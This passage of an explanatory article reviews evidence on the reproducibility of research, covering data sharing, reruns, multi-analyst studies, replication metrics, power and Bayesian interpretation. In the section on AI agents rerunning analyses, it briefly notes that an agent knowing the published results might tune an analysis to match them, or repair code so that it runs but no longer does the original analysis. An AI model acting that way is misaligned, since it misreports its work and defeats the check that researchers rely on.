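Naudet and colleagues selected 37 clinical trials from The BMJ and PLOS Medicine, which both require researchers to share their trial data. They followed each article's instructions for obtaining the data and sent up to three reminders. They received usable data for 17 trials (46%), well short of the 80% they had set as acceptable. They fully reproduced the main results of 14 of the 17. Two others contained discrepancies that didn't alter the conclusion, and the description of the last was too unclear to follow. Code was available for only seven trials, and in six cases the reanalysts needed more information from the original researchers. The 82% success rate may overstate how often trial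 results in general can be reproduced, since researchers who are confident in their results may be more willing to share data.

*Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* applied a similar test to 62 trials that the European drug regulator had considered. Data were available for only ten trials, and the reanalysts reproduced the conclusions of all ten.

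The largest comparison comes from outside medicine. SCORE, a research programme that tests published claims in the social and behavioural sciences, took a random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) reports that data were available for 144 papers (24%). For another 38, the SCORE teams could rebuild the data set from its sources. They tested 143 of these 182 papers and reproduced 54% precisely. The figure rises to 74% with approximate matches, defined as an effect within 15% of the original or a p-value within 0.05 of it. Rates were higher for recent papers, for economics and political science, and for journals that require data sharing.

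| Survey | Studies selected | With usable data | Reproduced, of those tested | Reproduced, of all selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naudet and colleagues | 37 trials | 46% | 82% | 38% |
| European Medicines Agency trials | 62 trials | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Miske and colleagues, precise matches | 600 papers | 30% | 54% | about 16% |

The final figure for Miske and colleagues assumes that the untested data sets would have done as well as the tested ones. In all three surveys, missing data prevented far more confirmations than failed reruns did. A headline such as "82% of trials reproduced" should therefore include the number of trials the percentage is based on.

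The measured rate of reproducibility also depends on whether a survey counts individual numbers or whole articles. *The academic impact of Open Science* (2025) describes a study of 35 psychology articles with reusable data. About 95% of the individual numbers matched to within 10%, but 13 of the 35 articles contained at least one number that the researchers could not reproduce, even with the authors' help.

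Studies of health records are harder to rerun than trials, because selecting the right patients and time periods can take thousands of lines of code. The REPEAT Initiative reran 150 published studies in the databases that the original investigators had used. *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data* (Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the original and new effect sizes. The ratio of the original effect to the new one had a median of 1.0 and ranged from 0.3 to 2.1, with half of the ratios between 0.9 and 1.1. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor matches to incomplete reporting and database updates.

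When an effect is modest, a ratio of 0.9 between the original result and the reproduction can change the conclusion. Many of these studies report a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients in two groups suffer some event. If the original hazard ratio was 0.90, patients on the drug had events at a rate 10% lower than the comparison group. If the reproduction gives 1.00, the ratio between the two results is 0.9, but the drug now appears to have no effect.

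### What a matching number proves

A successful rerun shows that particular steps, applied to a particular data set, produce the published numbers. It can repeat a bias in the original analysis, as happened with the Oscar study, and it does not show whether the data are trustworthy.

*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025) recalculated 4,095 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, from the numbers printed in the reviews. It selected these meta-analyses because each included at least one retracted trial. The recalculated results matched 95.3% of the published ones exactly, so nearly all the calculations were correct even though they used evidence that a journal had withdrawn.

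Repeating a review from an earlier stage can reveal more differences. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (2026) repeated ten reviews of medical treatments from the literature search onwards. The people who extracted the trial data did not at first know the original findings. In eight of the ten reviews, the new summary estimate or the width of its confidence interval differed from the original by more than 10%. After the researchers resolved discrepancies in the choice of trials and the extracted data, five still differed by that much. Only a rerun from the beginning would have revealed these differences, because the published numbers already reflect every choice the reviewers made.

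### AI agents that rerun published analyses

Rerunning a study can take an expert weeks, so researchers have begun to give the job to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans the work, writes code, runs it and reacts to the output. An early test, *Large Language Model-Based Agents for Automated Research Reproducibility* (2025), used OpenAI's GPT-4o on five published studies of Alzheimer's disease. The agents approximately reproduced about half of the main findings, but their statistical methods differed somewhat from the original ones in every attempt. The agents received only part of each paper, so missing information may explain some of the failures.

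Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, ran a much larger test with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They chose 20 papers based on SEER, a US cancer registry, and split the papers' findings into 2,190 claims. They counted a number as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published one. The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims, came within 10% on another 3.5%, and failed on 19.2%. The share of claims reproduced ranged from 53% to more than 99% across papers. The agent fully reproduced a smaller share of the findings, 64% (579 of 901), because one finding can contain several claims.

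The agent's own mistakes caused only 48 of the 420 failures. Problems with the data caused 251, often because the registry no longer supplies the version the original researchers used. For example, it removed Detroit from its releases in 2022, so nobody can recreate some of the older patient groups exactly. In 47 cases the paper did not describe the analysis well enough, and in 28 the agent had to approximate software it could not run. A human analyst would have run into most of the same obstacles.

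These results show that agents can now do much of the coding for a rerun, but people still had to prepare the material. Liu and colleagues assembled 39 data tables and 40 manuals and other documents by hand, with expert advice on which population figures to match with which cancer records.

The agent also had the published paper, including the results it was trying to obtain. A person or machine that knows the published results can keep adjusting an analysis until it matches them, so a match is weaker evidence than one from an analyst who did not know them. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by having a second agent check the method as well as the number. An agent may also repair broken code so that it runs but no longer does the original analysis. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) therefore checks whether repaired code returns the original results as well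 as whether it runs.

### Analysing the same data another way

A rerun repeats the original researchers' choices, including ones other experts would have made differently. Northside's team had to choose a definition of sepsis, a way to handle missing blood tests, and whether to count one stay per patient or all of them. If each choice had two justifiable options, there would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 reasonable analyses, and the published AUC of 0.80 would come from one of them. If the other seven gave values between 0.78 and 0.81, the result would be robust to these choices. If they gave values from 0.66 to 0.80, readers would want to know why the team had chosen one that gave the highest value.

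An alternative analysis has to be justifiable and answer the same question. Sometimes a new analysis corrects a mistake. *Mislabeling and inappropriate analysis* (2026), a letter about a trial of heat-safety training for farm workers, objected that the trial's analysis had not properly accounted for the grouping of workers into crews. Members of a crew share the same fields and weather, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 unconnected workers. The trial team did not give the critics their data, but they did redo the analysis, and two of three significant effects were no longer significant. A result that disappears when a mistake is corrected has failed a check of its correctness, which is more serious than being sensitive to a choice between justifiable analyses.

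#### Reanalysed trials

In *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (2014), Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues searched the medical literature for published reanalyses of clinical trials. They found only 37, five of them by entirely independent researchers. In 13 of the 37 (35%), the reanalysts reached a different conclusion from the original authors about which patients should get the treatment. In nine of these, they concluded that more patients should get it.

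Naudet and colleagues, by contrast, found no changed conclusions in the 16 trials that they were able to reanalyse. The two results are compatible because they deliberately repeated the original methods, while most of the reanalysts in the 2014 survey had changed the statistical approach or the definition of the outcome. Selective publication probably widened the gap, since journals have more reason to print a reanalysis that overturns a trial than one that confirms it. The 35% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all trials whose conclusions would change on reanalysis.

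#### Many teams, one data set

A fairer method is to give the same data to many teams and publish every answer. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues did this with 70 teams in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020). The data were brain scans of 108 people making decisions involving risk. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses and reported for each whether a certain brain region showed significant activity. No two teams analysed the scans in exactly the same way. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* also uses these scans.

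*The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the experiment, lists the share of teams that answered yes to each hypothesis. The share was 84% for one hypothesis and about 6% for three, so most teams agreed on those four. For the other five, it was between roughly a fifth and just over a third. When 37% of teams say yes, two teams picked at random will contradict each other 47% of the time (2 × 0.37 × 0.63), but a reader who saw only one of the 70 analyses could not know this.

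A yes-or-no answer exaggerates some of these differences. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that teams could produce very similar maps of brain activity and still give opposite answers, because a small difference is enough to move a result across the threshold. Agreement also varies between fields. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports a 2025 experiment with a different technique, which uses light to measure brain activity. The experiment compared 38 analyses, and at least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses.

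In SCORE's second study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Balazs Aczel and colleagues took one claim from each of 100 papers and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the data. Other researchers judged whether the analyses were statistically appropriate. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect within a narrow margin of the original, but 74% led to the same conclusion.

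Northside's trial of the sepsis alerts shows how both figures can be true. The original analysis found that the alerts saved 28 minutes, with a standard error of 10. Suppose a second analyst adjusts for the patients' age and gets 24 minutes with the same standard error. The estimate has changed by a seventh, but the p-value is 0.02 and the conclusion is the same. If a third analyst gets 19 minutes, the p-value is 0.06, and anyone who relies on the usual threshold will report that the alerts had no significant effect. The 74% is somewhat reassuring for a reader who needs to know whether alerts help at all, but a hospital calculating whether the time saved is worth the cost should pay more attention to the 34%.

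Comparisons with medicine are uncertain because the studies differ so much. Liu and colleagues also had AI agents look for reasonable alternative analyses of their cancer papers. At least one agent flagged a possible major change in 55 of the 579 findings that had passed the rerun (9.5%), but only 14 findings were flagged by more than one. A doctor on the research team examined ten flagged results. In nine, the alternative was either not defensible or did not change the finding in an important way, and one remained unresolved. In one of the nine, an agent's different definition of bone cancer added 3,974 records and made an improvement in survival statistically significant, but those records probably did not belong in the study.

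Liu and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign for medical research. The evidence is thin because it rests on one expert's reading of ten cases from a single registry, and the researchers had excluded every finding that failed the rerun. Many of the papers also report how often a cancer occurs, which involves fewer choices than testing whether a drug works. The experiment does show that alternatives are now easy to generate, though it still takes an expert to decide which are defensible.

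#### Errors that every analysis shares

If all eight of Northside's analyses gave an AUC near 0.80, that would show the result did not depend on those three choices. It would not count as eight confirmations, because every analysis would use the same 120 patients with sepsis. If those patients happened to be unusually easy to identify, all eight AUCs would be too high. The standard error would still be about 0.02, however many people analysed the data.

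The same goes for flaws in how researchers collected the data. In the breast cancer study with the reported AUC of 0.943, patients had received one of two drug combinations. Baggerly and Coombes found from the dates in the files that the laboratory had processed all the samples from one treatment group before any from the other, and had used a different scanner for the second group. Any difference in gene activity between the groups could come from the patients or from the scanner. No reanalysis can separate the two, because no sample from the first group was run on the second scanner. That would require new measurements of both groups on both scanners.

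## Repeating a study with new data and comparing the results

New data can show whether a result depended on the particular patients in the original study, or on how its researchers treated and measured them. Before collecting any data, the second team has to decide how closely to copy the original study, how many patients to recruit, and what will count as the same result, because the definition of results reproducibility doesn't specify these.

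Suppose a trial of 400 patients finds that a drug shortens hospital stays by an average of 0.50 days, with a standard error of 0.20 days and a p-value of about 0.01. A second hospital plans to repeat the trial.

### How closely to copy the original

The second hospital can use the same drug, dose and outcome, but it cannot recreate the conditions at the original hospital at the time of the first study. If hospitals have since begun to send all patients home sooner, the drug has less room to shorten their stays. The team could keep its patients in for as long as the original hospital did, to find out whether the original result was right, or follow current practice, to find out whether the drug is useful now.

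*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) reports on the part of the SCORE programme that repeated published studies with new data. It gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama, about presidents or about national leaders in general. Calling a new study a replication therefore assumes that its differences from the original don't matter, and people often start disputing that assumption once the results disagree. To limit such disputes, Tyner and colleagues used the original materials where they could and had other researchers review each plan in advance.

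Researchers seldom repeat a medical trial exactly. The review *Reproducibility of clinical research in critical care* distinguishes a retest, which uses the same methods on new patients, from an approximate repeat, which makes minor changes to the patients, setting, treatment, outcome or analysis. Every repeat it found was approximate. When an approximate repeat disagrees with the original, the cause may be chance, an error in either study, or one of the changes, so the team repeating the study should list the changes before it starts.

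### How many patients to include

A repeat study with the same number of patients as the original often has too little statistical power. In 1992 Steven Goodman calculated that if the original p-value was 0.05 and the true effect is exactly what the original study found, an identical study has only a 50% chance of reaching significance.

A result is significant at the 0.05 level when its z-score, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, is at least 1.96. If the true effect equals the original estimate, the z-scores of identical repeats scatter around the original z-score with a standard deviation of 1. An original p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z-score of 1.96, so half of the repeats fall short of significance. A p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a z-score of 2.58. The average repeat is then 0.62 above the threshold, and 73% of repeats reach significance.

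However, the true effect is unlikely to equal the estimate. The original z-score and the repeat's each contain a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The margin of 0.62 is then 0.44 standard deviations, and the probability falls to 67%. Greater uncertainty would bring it even closer to 50%.

| Original p-value | Original z-score | Chance that an identical repeat is significant, if the true effect equals the estimate | The same chance, allowing for uncertainty about the true effect |
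|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 2.58 | 73% | 67% |
| 0.001 | 3.29 | 91% | 83% |

Even the last column is too optimistic for most trials, because it treats large and small effects as equally plausible beforehand. In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, van Zwet, Gelman, Goodman and colleagues (2023) replaced this assumption with an estimate based on the z-scores of the main results of 23,551 trials in the Cochrane Database, a large collection of evidence on medical treatments. Each z-score is the sum of a true value and a random error with a variance of 1. They estimated the distribution of the true values by removing that variance from the observed spread, then simulated a million trials, each with an identical repeat.

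When the original p-value was between 0.01 and 0.05, only 37% of repeats were significant in the same direction. This rose to 48% for p-values between 0.005 and 0.01, 58% for those between 0.001 and 0.005, and 86% for those at or below 0.001. The last figure is high because that group includes many p-values far below 0.001. For a p-value of exactly 0.001, *Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication* (2025) gives an estimate of 64% from the same database, compared with 83% in the table.

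Low power explains much of this. van Zwet and colleagues estimate that the median trial had a 13% chance of detecting its true effect, although researchers usually plan for 80% or 90%. A trial with so little power reaches significance mainly when chance has inflated its estimate. Among trials with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, half overestimated the effect by at least 56%. But 95% of them found the correct direction of the effect, so a repeat that misses significance is often a poor reason to conclude that a treatment does nothing. These figures describe an average trial in the database, and a trial may do better if there are unusually good reasons to expect a large effect.

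*Predicting replicability*, which pools data from several large replication projects, shows a similar pattern outside medicine. About 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with a larger p-value.

Goodman took the low probabilities as a sign that p-values overstate the evidence. In *A comment on replication, p-values and evidence*, Senn (2002) accepted the calculation, apart from small details, but rejected that conclusion. If one p-value of 0.05 made a second significant result nearly certain, doctors could count the second trial as evidence before anyone had run it. Senn also noted that a long series of trials, half of them significant, would be convincing evidence that a treatment works. The probability of a significant repeat depends on the size of the next trial as well as on the evidence from the last one. Senn's argument is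 sound, but he still agreed with Goodman's practical warning that anyone planning to repeat a marginally significant study should expect that the result may not recur.

The number of patients therefore depends on how large an effect the second hospital expects. For 80% power, it would need roughly these numbers:

| Assumption about the true effect | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.50 days | 500 |
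| About 0.50 days, with the uncertainty of the original estimate | 730 |
| 0.32 days, if the original overestimated the effect by 56% | 1,220 |
| 0.25 days, half the original estimate | 2,000 |

The top row shows conditional power, which is calculated on the assumption that the original estimate is true, and the row below it shows predictive power. According to *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018), a repeat needs 0.52 to 2 times the original number of patients for 80% conditional power and 0.61 to 3.7 times for 80% predictive power, depending on the original p-value. *Power Calculations for Replication Studies* (2020) also considers recruiting in stages, so that a team can stop early if the remaining patients are unlikely to change the result.

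### One pair of results under several rules

The second hospital recruits 711 patients, which gives its study almost 80% predictive power. It finds that the drug shortens stays by 0.25 days, half the original estimate, with a standard error of 0.15 and a p-value of about 0.10. Whether this result agrees with the original depends on the criterion used. Heyard and colleagues match each of their 50 metrics to the question it can be used to answer. Eight of these metrics give the following results here.

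| Question | Measure | Result in the example | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are both results significant in the same direction? | Significance rule | p-values of 0.01 and 0.10 | No |
| Does the repeat's 95% confidence interval contain the original estimate? | Confidence interval | −0.04 to 0.54 contains 0.50 | Yes |
| Is the repeat's estimate in the range that the original predicts, allowing for chance in both? | Prediction interval | 0.01 to 0.99 contains 0.25 | Yes |
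| Do the two studies together show an effect? | Meta-analysis | 0.34 days, p about 0.005 | Yes |
| Is the repeat's effect clearly too small for the original study to have detected reliably? | Small telescopes | 0.25 is not significantly below 0.30 | Yes |
| Does the repeat fit the original effect better than no effect? | Replication Bayes factor | 1.5 times as probable | Barely |
| Would the repeat persuade someone who doubted the original? | Sceptical p-value | The estimate would have to be at least 0.58 | No |
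| Are the two effects different or equivalent? | Correspondence test | The data show neither | Undecided |

The significance rule compares each study's estimate with zero, not with the other study's estimate. Two trials could both find a reduction of 0.30 days, with standard errors of 0.15 and 0.16, and the second would still count as a failed replication because the p-values would be 0.046 and 0.061.

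A direct comparison uses the difference between the estimates, which is 0.25 days with a standard error of √(0.20² + 0.15²), also 0.25 days. A difference of one standard error is unremarkable, so the two results are compatible, but the underlying effects may still differ. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.24 to 0.74 days, so the drug could work equally well in both hospitals or much better in the original one. The correspondence test therefore has a separate requirement for equivalence, with a margin the team chooses beforehand. If the team treated effects within 0.20 days of each other as equivalent, these data would be too imprecise to show either a difference or equivalence.

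A meta-analysis gives more weight to the more precise study. Dividing 1 by each squared standard error gives weights of 25 for the original and 44 for the repeat. The weighted average is 0.34 days, with a standard error of 0.12. However, this average includes the original result, so it is not an independent check of that result. If the original estimate had been 0.50 days with a standard error of 0.10, and the repeat had found no effect, the pooled estimate would still be 0.35 days, with a p-value below 0.0001.

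The statistician Yoav Benjamini made this distinction at the 2015 workshop that the National Academies summarised. In his account, a meta-analysis tests for an effect in at least one study, whereas replicability requires evidence of an effect in at least two. He measures the evidence for replicability with an r-value, which for two studies is the larger of the two p-values. The r-value for the drug is 0.10, so the evidence that the drug worked in both hospitals is weak, although the evidence that it worked in at least one is strong.

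The FDA's practice of asking for more than one trial of a new drug is a similar standard. It often meant at least two significant trials, according to van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis in *True and false positive rates for different criteria of evaluating statistical evidence*. The strength of this standard depends on the total number of trials, including those without significant results. If a drug does nothing, each trial has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit, so the chance that two trials both do is 0.06%. With ten trials, the chance that at least two do is 2.5%, about 40 times as high.

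The small-telescopes measure starts from the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, here 0.30 days. If the repeat's estimate were significantly below that, the original study would have had too few patients to detect the effect, except by luck. The sceptical p-value is much stricter. It is based on an imaginary doctor who, before the original trial, believed the effect was probably near zero, just firmly enough to remain unconvinced by a saving of 0.50 days. This doctor would expect the true effect to lie within about half a day of zero in either direction. A repeat with 711 patients would have to find a saving of at least 0.58 days, more than the original did, to conflict with that belief.

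The choice of rule therefore affects how many patients the team needs. *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* shows that the number needed to satisfy the sceptical p-value grows without limit as the original p-value approaches 0.012, almost exactly the p-value of the drug trial. *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* (2024) describes a rule that adds the two p-values, so that a very strong original can make up for a slightly weak repeat. For 80% power, this rule can need up to 10.6% fewer patients than the significance rule, which requires both studies to be significant.

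Recruiting more patients can also reverse the results of the two rules. Suppose the second hospital had recruited 6,400 patients and still found a saving of 0.25 days, with a standard error of 0.05. The p-value would be below one in a million, so the repeat would pass the significance rule. But its confidence interval, 0.15 to 0.35, would not contain the original estimate of 0.50, so it would fail the interval rule, which the smaller repeat had passed.

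### Thirteen measures for the same replications

In SCORE's replications, the success rate depended heavily on how success was defined and counted. Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Their studies were usually larger than the originals, with a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect. By the significance rule, 55.1% of claims replicated, as did 49.3% of papers when several claims from one paper were counted as parts of a single result. Across 13 measures of success, the rate for papers ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

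The highest figure came from meta-analysis, which includes the original evidence. Measures that compare the two effect sizes tended to give some of the lowest figures, because they count a much smaller effect as a failure even if it is clearly above zero. Many effects did shrink, and the median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The figures also varied partly because several measures suited only some of the papers, and one suited only about two-thirds of them.

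Effect sizes would probably have shrunk somewhat even without misconduct or mistakes, because Tyner and colleagues chose only positive claims. Most of these had passed a significance threshold, and such claims include more overestimates than underestimates. When researchers gave their own judgments of whether a study had replicated, they almost always followed the significance rule, so these judgments added little independent information.

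No measure of replication success is best for every purpose. Heyard and colleagues cite a simulation that compared several under different amounts of publication bias and found that none was best overall. Of the 49 large projects in their review, 35 compared effect sizes, 32 used significance and nine used meta-analysis. Most used more than one measure, which is reasonable if the team names its main measure in advance. If the team waits until the data are in, a supporter of the drug can defend choosing meta-analysis and a critic can defend choosing significance.

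The main rule should follow from the decision the result will inform. If the drug is worth its price only when it saves at least 0.20 days, the second hospital could decide beforehand to adopt it if the whole confidence interval is above 0.20, reject it if the whole interval is below 0.20, and otherwise call the result inconclusive. The actual interval, −0.04 to 0.54, includes 0.20, so the result is inconclusive and the hospital needs more patients. Reporting only that the replication "failed" would hide the need for more patients.

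Judging replication takes particular care when the original study found no effect. Under a rule that compares only statistical significance, two tiny trials of an effective drug could both miss its benefit and count as a successful replication. An equivalence test avoids this by requiring enough data to show that any effect is negligible.

### Results in biomedical research

Biomedical projects that checked earlier research have used very different rules. In 2011, Florian Prinz and colleagues at the drug company Bayer described what happened when their laboratories tried to build on published findings. Begley and Ellis reported on the 53 landmark experiments in 2012. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated laboratory experiments from prominent papers (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*). The Brazilian Reproducibility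 Initiative, which published its results in 2025, repeated experiments from Brazilian laboratories. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022) used a laboratory robot called Eve in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*. The critical-care review compared trials that other researchers had published.

| Project | What it compared | What counted as success | Result |
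|---|---|---|---|
| Prinz and colleagues | Published findings and Bayer's own data | No inconsistency that stopped or seriously delayed a drug project | Almost two-thirds of projects had such inconsistencies |
| Begley and Ellis | 53 landmark experiments | A finding solid enough to base drug development on | 6 of 53 (11%) |
| Errington and colleagues | 112 effects in cancer biology | Success on at least three of five measures | 39 of 97 positive effects (40%) and 12 of 15 null effects (80%) |
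| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative | 47 laboratory experiments | Five measures, each reported separately | 15% to 45%, depending on the measure |
| Roper and colleagues | 74 statements about drugs and genes | A significant change in the published direction | 22 of 74 (30%) |
| *Reproducibility of clinical research in critical care* | 63 intensive-care treatments | The same verdict in the original and all repeats: effective, ineffective or harmful | 28 of 63 (44%) |

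These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be ranked against each other. The two drug-company reports used a commercial standard, under which a real but fragile effect could count as a failure. They also did not identify the studies, so outsiders cannot apply a different standard to the same data. The cancer biology project published its data. Its success rate for null effects may be high partly because two studies can easily both fail to find an effect.

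The Brazilian project planned to repeat each experiment in three different laboratories and combine the results. Using several laboratories protects against mistakes by any one of them and shows how much results vary between them. Even so, the project's success rate was three times as high by the most lenient measure as by the strictest.

#### The robot study

Roper and colleagues tested repeatability and reproducibility separately. Their software searched 12,260 papers on breast cancer and extracted 35,925 statements that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene. The researchers selected 74 of these statements, and two teams tested them with Eve on two types of breast cancer cell. The teams worked in the same laboratory, months apart, with slightly different procedures.

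Roper and colleagues called a statement repeatable if at least one team found a significant change, in either direction, in at least one type of cell. Of the statements tested, 43 (58%) met this standard. A statement was reproducible if it held in the published direction and in the type of cell used in the original paper, and only six did. Sixteen held in the published direction in a different type of cell, which the team called robust. One statement was in both groups, so 21 different statements were reproducible, robust or both.

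A result can be fully repeatable but not reproducible, as tests of the cancer drug etoposide showed. The software had extracted the statement that etoposide raises the activity of a gene called p53, but both teams found a significant decrease in both types of cell. People who then read the original paper found that it concerned a different variant of the gene, so the robot had not tested the paper's actual claim.

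The 58% also comes from a lenient rule, since two teams and two cell types gave each statement up to four chances to pass. If the four tests were independent, a statement about a drug with no effect could pass up to 19% of the time. A stricter rule, such as requiring both teams to find the same change, would have reduced these false passes.

Automation could make replication much cheaper. Roper and colleagues estimate that testing the remaining statements would cost about $278 each, compared with $52,574 for each paper that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology completed. But a single statement about one drug and one gene is far simpler than the main results of a paper, and the higher figure includes the cost of corresponding with the original researchers.

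#### The critical-care trials

The critical-care review started with 158 treatments tested in intensive-care patients. Only 66 had a repeat with at least 90% as many patients as the original trial, and for three of those the repeat was still under way. The repeats succeeded for 28 of the remaining 63 treatments (44%). Half of those 28 were consistently ineffective in trials. Only 11 treatments were effective in the original trial and in every repeat.

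When every repeat must agree, a treatment with more trials is less likely to pass. If each trial has 80% power, the chance that all of them detect a real benefit is 64% for two trials and 51% for three. As expected, the treatments that failed the test had more repeats on average than those that passed, 1.9 compared with 1.3.

Repeats that were too small probably do not explain most of the disagreement. Among the treatments with inconsistent results, the average original trial had 147 patients and the average repeat had 549, almost four times as many. But across all the treatments with repeats, the average difference between treated and untreated patients in the risk of the main outcome fell from 16.0 percentage points in the original trials to 8.4 in the repeats. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients, so the smaller effect offset much of the increase in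 size.

For 14 treatments, the original trial found a benefit but the repeats found none, or found harm. For four others, the original trial found no benefit but a repeat did. The review cites prone ventilation, in which staff turn a patient on a breathing machine face down, as a reason not to abandon a treatment after one disappointing trial.

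## Deciding what a repeat shows about the truth of a claim

Doctors should lose some confidence in a treatment after one disappointing trial and gain some after one successful repeat. How much their confidence should change depends mainly on how plausible the claim was beforehand and on whether the two studies could be wrong for the same reason.

### "Reproducible" as a substitute for "true"

Scientists often treat "reproducible" as if it meant "true", a habit that Goodman and colleagues warned against in 2016. In a workshop talk that the National Academies summarised, Goodman gave the example of a paper by Begley and Ioannidis where "reproducible", "replicable" and "validated" all related to finding out whether a claim was true.

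Goodman suspected that standard statistics encourages researchers to confuse whether a result would recur with whether it is true. Most medical researchers use frequentist methods, which define probability as how often something would happen if a study were run many times. A drug either works or it doesn't, however often someone tests it, so these methods give no probability that it works, though researchers can still ask whether the result would recur. At the same workshop, Valen Johnson calculated how far a p-value can be from the probability that a drug does nothing. If a drug was as likely to work as not before the study, a p-value of 0.05 still leaves a probability of at least 20% that it has no effect.

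Ronald Fisher, who did much to popularise significance testing, wrote in 1926 that scientists should regard a fact as established only if a properly designed experiment "rarely fails" to give a significant result. Goodman thought that science would improve considerably if even a few researchers followed this rule. The experiment must be properly designed because one with a built-in error may also give a significant result nearly every time. Goodman described repeats as a step towards certainty, not the goal. He added that scientists trust a clinical trial more than an observational study with an identical standard error, and that no formula captures all such judgements of quality.

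The Center for Open Science distinguishes credibility from truth. It defines credibility as how much confidence a study deserves, given its methods, control of bias, precision and caution. Repeatability is only one part of this, along with others such as how the researchers handled competing interests and whether they used valid measures. The organisation is replacing "reproducibility" with "trustworthiness" in its mission statement. A careful study can be credible in this sense and still be wrong by chance. Credibility is a sensible standard for judging researchers, but a doctor choosing a treatment also needs some idea of how likely it is that the treatment works.

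### How a second study changes the probability

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a claim is true after a positive study. Suppose Northside's researchers test 1,000 blood proteins, one study for each, to see whether the protein rises on the day before sepsis begins. Only 10% of them do, so 100 of the claims are true and 900 are false. Each study has 80% power and a 5% chance of a positive result when the claim is false. The studies will therefore be positive for 80 of the true claims and 45 of the false ones. Of these 125 positive results, 80 are correct, so a claim with one positive study has a 64% probability of being true.

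A second hospital now repeats all 125 studies on its own patients. Of the 80 true claims, 64 come out positive again, but about two of the 45 false ones also do. A claim with two positive studies is therefore about 97% likely to be true. If the repeat fails, the claim belongs to a group of 16 true claims and about 43 false ones, and the probability that it is true falls from 64% to 27%.

Multiplying the odds by Bayes factors gives the same results. A positive study multiplies the odds by 16 (0.80 ÷ 0.05), and a negative one multiplies them by 0.21 (0.20 ÷ 0.95). After a positive study and a failed repeat, the claim is therefore still more probable than the 10% it started at.

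A failed repeat is weaker evidence against a claim if the repeat itself may have been flawed. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, also use Bayesian reasoning to interpret failed replications, and stress that every attempt relies on background assumptions. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the second hospital's equipment is faulty and would find nothing whether or not the claim is true. A failure then lowers the probability that the claim is true from 64% to 42%, instead of to 27%.

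These figures also assume that the reader knows about every study. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated what happens when several teams test the same claim and a reader knows only that at least a certain number succeeded:

probability of truth = R × T ÷ (R × T + F)

Here R is the odds that the claim was true beforehand. T is the chance of at least that many positive studies if the claim is true, and F is that chance if it is false. Suppose ten teams test a claim with starting odds of 1 to 10, and each study has 80% power. Learning that at least one study was positive raises the probability that the claim is true to only 20%, because ten tests of a false claim have a 40% chance of producing at least one positive result. Learning that at least three were positive raises it to 90%, or to 74% if each study has only 20% power.

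Even three positive studies mean little when a claim is very implausible. At starting odds of 1 to 10,000, three or more positive studies out of ten leave the probability that the claim is true below 1%, and it takes eight to reach 70%. Moonesinghe and colleagues, who had genetics in mind, cite a survey in which 166 reported links between gene variants and common diseases had been studied at least three times, and only six held up consistently. They acknowledge that their formula does not account for bias.

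### When both studies share a flaw

Bias can make a second positive study almost useless as evidence. Suppose blood from the sickest patients at Northside tends to stand longer before the laboratory freezes it, and the levels of 30% of proteins rise in a sample while it stands. For these proteins, a study will be positive 80% of the time even if the level in the patient's body never rose. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the delay doesn't affect the results for true claims.

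Of the 900 false claims, 270 now concern a protein that increases in the tube. Tests of these produce 216 positive results, and tests of the other 630 produce about 32. With the 80 correct positive results, the total is about 328, so a claim with a positive result has only a 24% probability of being true.

The second hospital copies Northside's procedure exactly, including the delay. Of the 80 true claims, 64 come out positive again, but so do about 173 of the 216 false claims that the delay had produced and one or two of the other false claims. The probability that a positive claim is true rises from 24% to 27%. Even a hundred positive copies would leave it at 27%, because nearly all the remaining claims are either true or products of the delay, and both kinds come out positive 80% of the time.

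A failed exact repeat would lower the probability that the claim is true by six points, from 24% to 18%, while a successful one would raise it by only three. When studies may share a flaw, researchers therefore learn more from an exact repeat that fails than from one that succeeds. Without a shared flaw, either result changed the probability by more than 30 points.

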